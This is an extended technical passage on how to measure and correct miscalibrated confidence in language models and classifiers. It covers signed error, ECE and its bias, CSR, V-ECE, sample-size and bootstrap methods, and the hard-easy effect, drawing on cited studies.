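For Model A, the intercept with a fixed slope is +0.61, which confirms that the model is underconfident. Fitting the intercept and slope together gives 1.02 and 0.55. The slope is below 1 because Model A's confidences are too spread out, running from 0.60 to 0.95 while its accuracies run only from 0.75 to 0.90. Temperature scaling spread them even further. Its temperature of 0.78 corresponds to a slope of 1.28, because without an intercept it could raise the confidences only by spreading them out.

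| Original confidence | Accuracy | After temperature scaling | After slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ECE | | 0.083 | 0.035 |

A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore good evidence that a model is underconfident, but it doesn't show that temperature scaling is the right correction. If the slope and intercept fit much better than the temperature alone, part of the miscalibration is in the overall level of confidence.

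### Cumulative-difference plots

A cumulative-difference plot shows the direction of the error along the whole confidence scale, without bins. An evaluator sorts the answers from least to most confident and plots a running total of confidence minus correctness, divided by the total number of answers. The line falls where the model is underconfident and rises where it is overconfident. A steeper slope means a larger error, and the line's final value is the net signed error.

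If correct answers are spread evenly among answers with the same confidence, Model A's line falls to −0.06 after 400 answers and −0.10 after 800, then rises to −0.09. Model C's line falls to −0.055, then returns to zero. Model D's line rises to +0.055, then returns to zero and stays there. Models C and D share four summary figures, but their plots are easy to tell apart.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) cites two scores based on such running totals, from a 2022 paper by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. One is the line's greatest distance from zero, and the other is the distance between its highest and lowest points. Both are 0.10 for Model A. Neither has a sign, so the direction has to be read from the plot.

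### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that ECE treats a 5-point gap at 95% confidence like one at 55%. At 95%, a calibrated model is wrong once in 20 answers, and a 5-point gap doubles its error rate. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) uses only the wrong answers:

CSR = (1/*N*) Σ 1 / (1 − confᵢ), over the wrong answers

A wrong answer at 95% confidence counts as 20 answers, because a calibrated model makes an average of one mistake per 20 answers at that confidence. Model A has 100 wrong answers at 0.60, 40 at 0.80 and 20 at 0.95. These count as 250, 200 and 400 answers, or 850 in total. Model A gave 1,000 answers, so its CSR is 0.85. A calibrated model's expected CSR is 1, and a lower value means the model made fewer mistakes than its confidences implied.

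The net signed error, ECD and CSR all combine the same gaps, but with different weights.

| | Net signed error | ECD | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a gap at 0.60 | 1 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Weight of a gap at 0.80 | 1 | 1.39 | 5 |
| Weight of a gap at 0.95 | 1 | 2.94 | 20 |
| Value if calibrated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Model B | +0.09 | +0.05 | 1.15 |
| Model C | 0 | +0.08 | 1.36 |
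| Model D | 0 | −0.05 | 0.86 |

All three measures agree on Models A and B. For the other two models, the answer depends on how much more an error at high confidence should count. Opposite errors can still cancel in ECD and CSR, but in different proportions. In Model A's CSR, 5 points of overconfidence on 200 answers at 0.95 confidence exactly offset 10 points of underconfidence on 400 answers at 0.80.

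CSR is mainly meant to detect overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues divide its excess over 1 by the standard deviation expected from a calibrated model, then convert the result into a "risk probability". For Model C, the excess is 4.7 standard deviations, so the risk probability is almost 100%. The name is misleading because the number measures how rarely a calibrated model would score this high or higher, not how likely the model is to be overconfident.

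The researchers tested the measure on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Without correction, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. That number fell to zero after Platt scaling and rose to ten after isotonic regression, which replaces confidences with a rising series of steps. The top step can have a confidence of exactly 1, where a single wrong answer makes CSR infinite. The same problem would arise with language models that often state 100% confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues leave a full study of how to cap such values to future work.

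### One temperature for a thousand classes

A single temperature moves the confidence of every top option in the same direction, so it can improve average calibration while making it worse for some groups of answers. Ao and colleagues tested for this in image classifiers by calculating mean confidence minus accuracy separately for the images of each class. For a vision transformer on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, temperature scaling cut ECE from 2.2% to 0.9%. ECE did not show that the share of classes on which the model was underconfident rose from 48.3% to 61.3%, or that the average gap between confidence and accuracy in those classes grew from 4.2 to 5.2 points.

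Ao and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling tends to overcorrect, but the full results in their supplement are more mixed. Of the 13 ImageNet classifiers, the share of underconfident classes rose for the four that started below 50% and fell for the nine that started above it. After scaling, the share was between 53% and 66% for every classifier except EfficientNet. When a model's average error is close to zero, we should expect some classes to be overconfident and others underconfident, so a share near half is weak evidence of overcorrection. The increase in average error among the vision transformer's underconfident classes is better evidence.

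Another reason for caution is that the score groups images by their true class, which nobody knows when the model gives its answer. Suppose a model labels 100 blurry photographs as cats with 80% confidence, and 80 of them show cats while the other 20 show dogs. The model is calibrated, but by this score it is underconfident by 20 points on cats and overconfident by 80 points on dogs. Some of the class errors in the study would therefore remain even in a perfectly calibrated model.

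Ao and colleagues correct this by giving each class its own temperature, lower for underconfident classes and higher for overconfident ones. This reduced the vision transformer's ECE a little further, to 0.7%. For EfficientNet, ordinary temperature scaling had barely changed the ECE of 14.5%, but class-wise scaling cut it to 1.4%. Free-text answers from a language model have no fixed classes, so a similar correction would need another grouping, such as the subject of the question.

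### What the correction changes in practice

Suppose a company sends every answer with a confidence below 0.85 to a person. With Model A's original confidences, it sends 800 of the 1,000 answers, and 660 of those are already right.

The company could correct the confidences by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on earlier questions. If those accuracies match the ones in the table, 0.60 becomes 0.75, and 0.80 and 0.95 both become 0.90. The company would then send only 400 answers. Temperature scaling would have the same effect here, but only narrowly, because it raises 0.80 to 0.854.

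Of the 400 answers that no longer go to a person, 360 are right and 40 are wrong. The company therefore accepts 60 wrong answers instead of 20, although the accepted answers are 90% accurate both before and after the correction. If 90% accuracy is good enough, the original confidences led to 400 unnecessary reviews.

The saving comes from the fixed threshold. A company that always reviews the 400 least confident answers would gain nothing from temperature scaling, which doesn't change the order of the answers. *Safety-Flag* makes the same point about content moderation, where scaling improved calibration but left the ranking of items for human review unchanged.

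## How many questions are needed to call a model underconfident

Because a test has a limited number of questions, another set of the same kind would give slightly different results. This chance variation is as likely to raise the net signed error as to lower it, but it tends to raise ECE and its two parts, because they count every chance difference between confidence and accuracy as a positive error. A test large enough to show that a model is underconfident overall may therefore be too small to measure its ECE accurately.

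### The margin of error of the net signed error

The net signed error is a plain average in which each answer contributes its confidence minus its correctness (1 or 0). The average is unbiased, which means that over many tests its mean would equal the model's true net signed error. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation in one test, is:

standard error = *s* / √*N*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual contributions and *N* is the number of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this formula for any score that averages over many independent questions, with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

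For Model A, *s* is about 0.37. With 1,000 questions, the interval around its net signed error of −0.09 is ±0.023, so the model is clearly underconfident. With 100 questions and the same error, the interval is ±0.07 and still excludes zero. With 50, it is ±0.10 and includes zero, so the result no longer establishes that the model is underconfident.

About 65 questions would be just enough for an interval around −0.09 to exclude zero. But a model whose true error is −0.09 would score closer to zero than that in about half of all tests, so an evaluator who plans for 65 questions has only an even chance of detecting the underconfidence. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. For a single net signed error of size *g*, an 80% chance of detection requires:

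*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *g*²

| True net signed error | Questions needed if *s* = 0.37 |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 |
| 9 points | 130 |
| 5 points | 430 |
| 2 points | 2,700 |
| 1 point | 10,700 |

Papers rarely report *s*, but *s* is close to √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)) if confidence doesn't vary much. For Model A the two happen to be equal. For Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's 100-question sentiment task, this approximation gives a margin of about 5 percentage points for GPT-4, which was underconfident by 13.5 points, and about 8 points for GPT-3.5, which was underconfident by only 0.15 of a point.

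### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Suppose a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 20 answers. On average 16 are right, but one test might have 14 right answers and another 18. The bin gaps are +0.10 and −0.10. These gaps average zero, but each test has an ECE of 0.10.

The table shows the average scores of a calibrated model that gives the same confidences as Model A, in the same proportions. Each confidence value has its own bin.

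| Questions | Average ECE | Average underconfidence part | Average overconfidence part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The two parts have the same average because their difference, the net signed error, averages zero. With 100 questions, chance alone produces an overconfidence part that averages more than twice Model A's 0.01. More bins would raise these figures.

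The bias is largest for calibrated models. When a model is badly underconfident in every bin, chance seldom reverses the sign of a gap, so taking the absolute value adds little bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* demonstrated this with simulated models whose true calibration error was known. Even with 5,000 samples, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of about 2% with 15 equal-width bins. With 200 samples, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

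The same study tested how easily an evaluator could detect miscalibration while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and an evaluator with fewer than 500 could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures are for the root-mean-square version of calibration error, so they don't apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

Detecting miscalibration with the net signed error would have taken far fewer samples in that simulation, because the model erred in the same direction at every confidence level. The sample-size formula gives about 3,900 samples for an 80% chance of detecting the 2% error, and about 140 for a 10% error. This advantage disappears for a model like Model C, whose errors cancel.

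Researchers can reduce the bias of ECE but can't eliminate it. Berta and colleagues prove this for a model that gives 50% confidence to every answer. If the model's true accuracy is *θ*, its calibration error is |*θ* − 0.5|, which has a sharp corner at 0.5. The average result of any estimator based on *N* answers is a polynomial in *θ*, which is smooth, so it can't match the calibration error at every *θ*.

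### Simulating a calibrated model

An evaluator can find the chance level for a particular test by simulation. The simulation keeps the model's confidences but replaces each right-or-wrong mark with a random one, so that an answer with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of counting as right. The simulated model is therefore calibrated by construction. The evaluator computes its ECE, repeats the process a few hundred times, and compares the real ECE with the simulated ones.

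In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) used 200 such simulations for each test and divided the real ECE by the simulated average. A calibrated model's ratio averages 1, but chance can raise an individual ratio to about 1.5. They tested models that, like Laya, return a probability for each option without generating text. Almost every model had a ratio above 1 on almost every question, often several times higher. The ratio doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so they also fitted temperatures. For Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, all the temperatures in the main calibration test were below 1, which indicates underconfidence.

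*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* uses a stricter threshold, the 95th percentile of 300 simulations, which a calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time. It reports these results for four groups of questions answered by Laya:

| Group | Questions | Net signed error | ECE | 95th percentile if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
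| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Score, 3–5 levels | 89 | +0.083 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The tutorial calls the first group underconfident, the second overconfident, and the other two within the range expected by chance. The yes-or-no group has more than twice the net underconfidence of the first group, but it has only 25 questions, so the evidence is much weaker.

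Net signed error suits this decision better than ECE because it distinguishes underconfidence from overconfidence. In the first group, ECE barely exceeds the threshold, while the net signed error is about three standard errors below zero. An evaluator can record the net signed error in the same simulations and check how often chance produces a value at least as far from zero as the observed one.

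The 25 questions in the yes-or-no group give borderline evidence of underconfidence. Laya got 24 right, with a mean confidence of 84.3%. A calibrated model with that mean confidence would get at least 24 right up to 8% of the time. The tutorial's advice not to trust the direction is reasonable, but the net signed error provides more evidence of underconfidence than the ECE comparison suggests.

### Bootstrap intervals

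A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by drawing new samples from the test itself. From a test of 1,000 answers, the computer draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages, so the net signed error, which is a simple average, doesn't need it. ECE has no equally simple formula for its margin of error.

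A bootstrap of this kind doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, because the original test already contains chance differences between confidence and accuracy, and resampling adds more. The intervals in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* are consistent with this. Over all 1,065 questions, Laya's ECE was 0.073, with an interval from 0.062 to 0.103 that extended almost three times as far above the estimate as below it. Such an interval also can't show that a model is calibrated, since even a calibrated model's resampled ECEs are almost always above zero.

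Bootstraps can also fail when a test contains very few mistakes. Laya's yes-or-no group had only one wrong answer, and about 36% of random draws would omit it. In those draws the model looks perfect, so the best temperature is the lowest the search allows. The bootstrap interval for this group's temperature was 0.20 to 0.88. This doesn't establish underconfidence, even though the interval lies entirely below 1, because the lower limit is just the lowest temperature in the search and the interval depends heavily on a single answer.

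### Comparing two models

Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 1,000 questions and have net signed errors of −0.09 and −0.06. If each version's per-question errors have a standard deviation of 0.37 and the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference is 0.03 ± 0.032, so the improvement could be due to chance.

A paired comparison subtracts one version's contribution from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of these differences. Questions that are hard for one version are often hard for the other, so part of the chance variation cancels. If the contributions have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference becomes 0.03 ± 0.023, which excludes zero. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because it improves precision without extra data.

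### Related questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But many tests include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the product of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. If Model A's 1,000 questions were as closely related as those in DROP, its margin would grow from ±0.023 to about ±0.07. Model A would still count as underconfident, but a net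 signed error of −0.05 would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

A bootstrap can account for related questions by resampling whole groups of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered calculations for such evaluations.

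Sharma and colleagues measured the penalty from miscalibration using paired comparisons, and resampled whole templates because their 500 support tickets came from only 15. Setting a ticket's priority too low carried twice the penalty per level of setting it too high. Choosing the priority with the lowest expected penalty, according to Jev's probabilities, added 1,220 units per 10,000 tickets compared with using its top answers. The interval was 600 to 2,040, so the direction is fairly clear even with 15 templates. For the English version of Laya, using the probabilities reduced the penalty by 900 units, but the interval ran from an increase of 380 to a reduction of 2,580.

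Laya's underconfident group of 681 questions probably needs a wider margin for the same reason. Its net signed error ranged from −0.22 on Japanese questions to +0.15 on Arabic ones, so the overall result depends partly on the mix of languages.

### When the confidence itself is biased

Adding more questions doesn't correct a biased measure of confidence. Sampled confidence is biased when the same replies determine both the model's answer and its confidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and an evaluator draws five replies. The more common answer will appear at least three times, and its share will average 69%, although the model gives each answer only 50% of the time. This bias raises measured confidence, so it can hide underconfidence.

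*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by choosing the answer from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. That share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives the chosen answer. Using one set of replies for both steps gives nearly the same result when one answer is clearly the most common, and drawing more replies per question also reduces the difference.

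### V-ECE and its lower bound

V-ECE, Berta and colleagues' estimator, addresses the upward bias of ECE by separating the answers that determine the direction of an error from those that measure its size. It divides the test at random into five groups, or folds. On four of them, it fits a recalibration map, a rule that converts each confidence into a corrected one. It then applies the map to the fifth fold and repeats the process until every answer has had a turn in the held-out fold. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the estimate is:

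V-ECE = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the original confidence, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sign *s*ᵢ is +1 if the map raises the confidence, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

The formula depends only on whether the corrected confidence is above or below the original. For Model A, a good map raises 0.60 and 0.80 and lowers 0.95. The three levels then contribute 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to the correct calibration error of 0.11. Raising 0.60 to 0.61 gives the same result as raising it to the true accuracy of 0.75.

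If the map wrongly raises 0.95, that level contributes −0.01 and the estimate falls to 0.09. A wrong sign can only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE is on average no higher than the true calibration error. Wrong signs are most likely where confidence is close to accuracy, and there they lower the estimate only slightly.

Ordinary ECE can be written with the same formula, but each bin's sign comes from the same answers being scored. Every bin therefore adds to the score, even when its gap is due to chance. In V-ECE, the signs come from other answers, so a calibrated model's expected score is zero. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which brings those estimates closer to the true value but can raise the average estimate slightly above it in small tests.

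The lower bound can be far below the true calibration error if the map is too simple. For example, temperature scaling lowers all of Model C's confidences, so every sign is −1. The estimate then equals the net signed error, which is zero, while the true calibration error is 0.11. Berta and colleagues' default map therefore starts with temperature scaling, then adds corrections from a series of small decision trees, which can raise some confidences and lower others.

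The same calculation estimates the two parts of ECE. Answers count towards the underconfidence part if the map raises their confidence and towards the overconfidence part if the map lowers it. On average, each estimate is also no higher than the true value. In three simulations, with an overconfident model, an underconfident one and a mixture, the method attributed the errors to the correct parts.

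### How V-ECE performed

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic models with a known calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers, eight for each of 22 datasets, and used a separate model to learn how often each prediction was right. They treated these rates as the truth and used them to draw three new sets of outcomes for each classifier. The tests had between about 950 and 9,600 cases.

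Most estimators that fit and score on the same answers overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of the draws. Versions of V-ECE with different maps did so in 13% to 34%, or 6% to 27% according to a table in the supplement. V-ECE can overestimate the error on a single test because the lower bound applies only to the average over many tests. The default V-ECE was typically 84% of the true error, while ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins was 133%.

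V-ECE was clearly more accurate in only some comparisons. For absolute calibration error, the default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using equal-count bins, and a version with a simpler map did slightly better. Estimators that score the answers they were fitted on were better at ranking two-class models by calibration, since a bias that all the models share doesn't change their order. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods tested, but those results concern the probabilities of all the classes, not just the top one.

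The classifiers predicted outcomes from tabular data on subjects such as electricity and bank marketing. None was a language model, and many were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. The benchmark measured only total calibration error, so the evidence for the separate estimates of underconfidence and overconfidence comes from the three simulations.

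## Why the sign follows the difficulty of the questions

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and its simplest cause is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Even if a test has enough questions to establish the sign of a model's net error, that sign therefore holds only for questions of about the same difficulty.

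Suppose a model states 85% confidence in every answer, whatever the question.

| Test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 85% | 60% | +25 points |
| Medium | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Easy | 85% | 97% | −12 points |

The model looks overconfident in the first test, calibrated in the second and underconfident in the third, although its confidence is equally uninformative in all three. An evaluator could get any result from +25 to −12 points by changing the mix of hard and easy questions.

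Most models lower their confidence on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 97% to 60% and confidence only from 90% to 75%, the net signed error goes from −7 to +15 points.

### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested for this effect in six chat models and five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Overall, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but results differed widely between the six question sets. The table gives averages over all eleven models for four of the sets, calculated from the published results.

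| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance test) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading questions from a college entrance test) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |

Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on both easy sets, SAT-EN and SciQ. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident by 3.4 points on SciQ and 1.7 on SAT-EN. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because the model is small. It was also the least accurate model on both sets, so the questions were harder for it than for the others. Its overconfidence on SAT-EN is well within the margin of error for 173 questions, about 5 points either way.

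On SciQ, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both had an ECE of 0.05, but GPT-4o was underconfident and Llama was overconfident. GPT-4o answered 96.9% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 92.0%, while Llama answered 91.1% correctly with a mean confidence of 94.5%. With 995 questions, the margins of error on these accuracies are about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2 points for Llama, too small to explain either gap.

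Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Of the four successful models, three were overconfident by less than 5 points and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15. These figures come from 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format.

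Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. SciQ was slightly easier than SAT-EN, but the models were less underconfident on it. The sets also differ in subject, format and number of options, and any of these could affect confidence.

The fifth set, HaluEval, is weak evidence for the effect. Models received a ready-made answer, which the prompt described as their own, and gave the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. All eleven models gave a mean probability above 52%, the share of answers that were true, which Michael and colleagues count as overconfidence. But that share doesn't measure how hard the task was. As with event forecasts, a low probability here can be a confident rejection, so the positive error shows that the models accepted too many answers or doubted the false ones too little.

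### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. It is the age-at-death task described earlier, with a permitted error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If a model guesses age *k* and the permitted error is *r* years, its true chance of being right is:

*P* = Σ *S*(*i*) × *q*(*i*), for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

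*S*(*i*) is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*(*i*) is the chance of dying at that age. Both come from US life tables. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest *P* any guess could achieve. It is easy to predict within 20 years when a man of 80 will die, because nearly every possible age at death fits in the range, but hard to predict a newborn's age at death to within a year, even for someone who knows the life tables.

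| Permitted error | Mean confidence | True chance of being right | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Between these two levels, the true chance rose by 82 points and confidence by 46. The models' confidence therefore changed with difficulty, but only a little more than half as much as it should have.

To compare models, the researchers fitted a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty. A slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty, provided the model's guesses are close to the best possible, as most were. The slope averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an early chat model, so its confidence changed almost as little as the imaginary model's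 constant 85%.

Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether answers relied on specific values from the tables. There was strong evidence of this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was still only 0.180. The hard-easy effect also remained in answers with no sign of memorisation. The distinction between reasoning and chat models is less clear than the averages suggest, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192.

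### School, college and expert questions

Another way to vary difficulty is by level of education. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used school and college questions from the MMLU exam collection and expert questions from GPQA, written by people who had a PhD or were studying for one. The table gives the biology results for Llama 3.2 90B when prompted to give several guesses and a probability for each.

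| Level | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 90.6% | 84.2% | −6.4 points |
| College | 93.6% | 82.8% | −10.8 points |
| Expert | 55.7% | 69.6% | +13.9 points |

The sign follows the model's accuracy more closely than the education level of the questions. Llama was more accurate on the college questions than on the school questions, and also more underconfident. In high-school physics, where it got 60.7% right, it was overconfident by 27.7 points. The expert biology set had no more than 100 questions, so the margin around +13.9 is at least 10 points either way. The expert questions also come from a different collection, so their style, as well as their difficulty, may have affected confidence.

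Confidence can even rise as accuracy falls. On 100 questions from each of two open-ended trivia sets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74% on NQ-open to 31% on SimpleQA, while its mean confidence rose from 77.2% to 87%. When GPT-4o was asked only to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, its estimate dropped from 75% on NQ-open to 25% on SimpleQA. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 36% in that experiment, so it was underconfident on the hard questions, the opposite of the usual pattern. However, Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6 points for this result. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different answers.

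Xu and colleagues conclude that models respond less to difficulty than people do. They compare the models with the human results in Moore and Healy's 2008 paper *The trouble with overconfidence*, which found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. The comparison is only approximate because the original questions were not available and the models answered different ones.

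### Is the effect a bias or a statistical artefact?

In a 1977 study of two-option questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence when people got fewer than about 75% right and underconfidence when they got more. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have argued about it for decades. One explanation was a bias such as looking mainly for evidence that supports the answer already chosen. This could explain overconfidence on hard questions, but Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, question whether it explains underconfidence on easy ones. They ask whether people switch to looking for evidence against their answers once a test becomes easy enough.

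Random error offers a simpler explanation. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same judgments could look overconfident or underconfident depending on how they were grouped. They reproduced both results with a model in which each person has a true judgment but reports it with random error.

Suppose a language model has a perfectly calibrated internal estimate for each two-option question. It randomly adds or subtracts 20 percentage points when stating its confidence, but never goes below 50% or above 100%. The questions are divided equally among three levels of difficulty.

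| True chance of being right | Stated confidence (half of answers each) | Mean confidence | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% or 75% | 62.5% | +7.5 points |
| 75% | 55% or 95% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 75% or 100% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |

The answers show a hard-easy effect when grouped by difficulty, because stated confidence at the ends of the scale can be wrong in only one direction. A reliability diagram instead groups answers by stated confidence. All the answers at 95% confidence come from the middle row, where the model is right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. The answers at 55% confidence also come from that row, so the model is underconfident by 20 points on those. The model is therefore overconfident in many of its most confident answers, even though it is underconfident on its easiest questions.

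Juslin and colleagues call the first of these patterns a scale-end effect. They also describe a problem that arises because accuracy is used twice, once to measure difficulty and once to calculate the signed error. Suppose a model whose confidence and true accuracy are both 85% takes two equally hard tests of 100 questions each and happens to get 80 right on one and 90 on the other. Chance alone then produces a hard-easy effect, because the model looks overconfident by 5 points on the test that seems harder and underconfident by 5 points on the one that seems easier.

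To estimate how much of the effect such problems explain, Juslin and colleagues analysed 17 data sets from their own laboratory, containing almost 40,000 responses. Before correction, each 10-point rise in accuracy went with a 6.3-point fall in the signed error. Correcting for scale-end effects alone reduced the fall to 4.1 points, and correcting for the double use of accuracy alone reduced it to 4.2. Together, the corrections reduced it to 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. But the interval was wide, from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so the data don't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers also warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

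The way researchers choose questions may matter too. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed a theory to explain both general overconfidence and the hard-easy effect. In theories of this kind, people's confidence roughly matches how well their knowledge works in everyday life, but test writers choose too many trick questions. Juslin and colleagues' review of 130 sets of results supports this idea. Average confidence was 73% both for questions drawn at random from a natural group, such as all the world's countries, and for questions chosen in other ways. But people got 72% of the randomly drawn questions right and only 64% of the others. Among hard tests with average accuracy of 65% in both groups, overconfidence was 5 points with random selection and 10 points without it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

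Other psychologists defended overconfidence as a real phenomenon. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues responded to both the psychological and the methodological criticisms in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996). Harvey (1997) objected that some overconfidence remains even with better-chosen questions, and that those who attribute it to random error use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

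### When the effect is informative

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further than Juslin and colleagues and argues that the effect reveals nothing about how good a judge someone is. The argument starts from the covariance between accuracy *d* and signed error *f* − *d* over a series of tests, where *f* is mean confidence:

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = sd(*d*) × [sd(*f*) × corr(*d*, *f*) − sd(*d*)]

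Here sd is the standard deviation and corr is the correlation. A hard-easy effect means the covariance is negative, which must happen if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A judge who always states 85% will show the effect, because sd(*f*) is zero. A judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question will also show it, because luck still makes accuracy vary.

However, Merkle's calculations assume that all the tests draw their questions from the same distribution of difficulty, so the tests differ only by chance. Tests of language models often differ far more than that. Suppose the true accuracies on a series of tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each test has 1,000 questions. Chance adds a standard deviation of only about 1 point. When accuracy rises by 10 points, signed error would then fall by about 0.05 points for a perfectly calibrated model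 and by the full 10 points for a model that always states 85%. The size of a hard-easy effect can therefore be much more informative about a model than its existence.

LifeEval avoids some of the statistical problems because it measures difficulty and accuracy with life tables instead of right and wrong answers, so luck can't make a question look harder than it is. Scale-end effects and unreliable confidence can still contribute to the hard-easy effect, which Michael and colleagues attribute to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. For every model except o3, the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes replies almost repeatable, so most of the noise must come from differences between questions rather than random variation between replies.

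Underconfidence on easy questions affects anyone who relies on a model's confidence, whatever its cause. But the models in the LifeEval test were badly overconfident on the one-year questions, so they are not underconfident in general.

### Close to 100% accuracy

Overall overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so a model that gets 97% of its answers right can be overconfident by at most 3 percentage points but underconfident by much more. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same point about people, who can more easily underestimate an extremely good performance than overestimate it.

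As models improve, their results on an old test therefore tend to shift towards underconfidence. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% and its mean confidence stays at 90%, its net signed error moves from +10 to −8 points, although the way it states confidence hasn't changed. A developer who responds by raising the model's confidence on all questions would make it more overconfident on harder ones.

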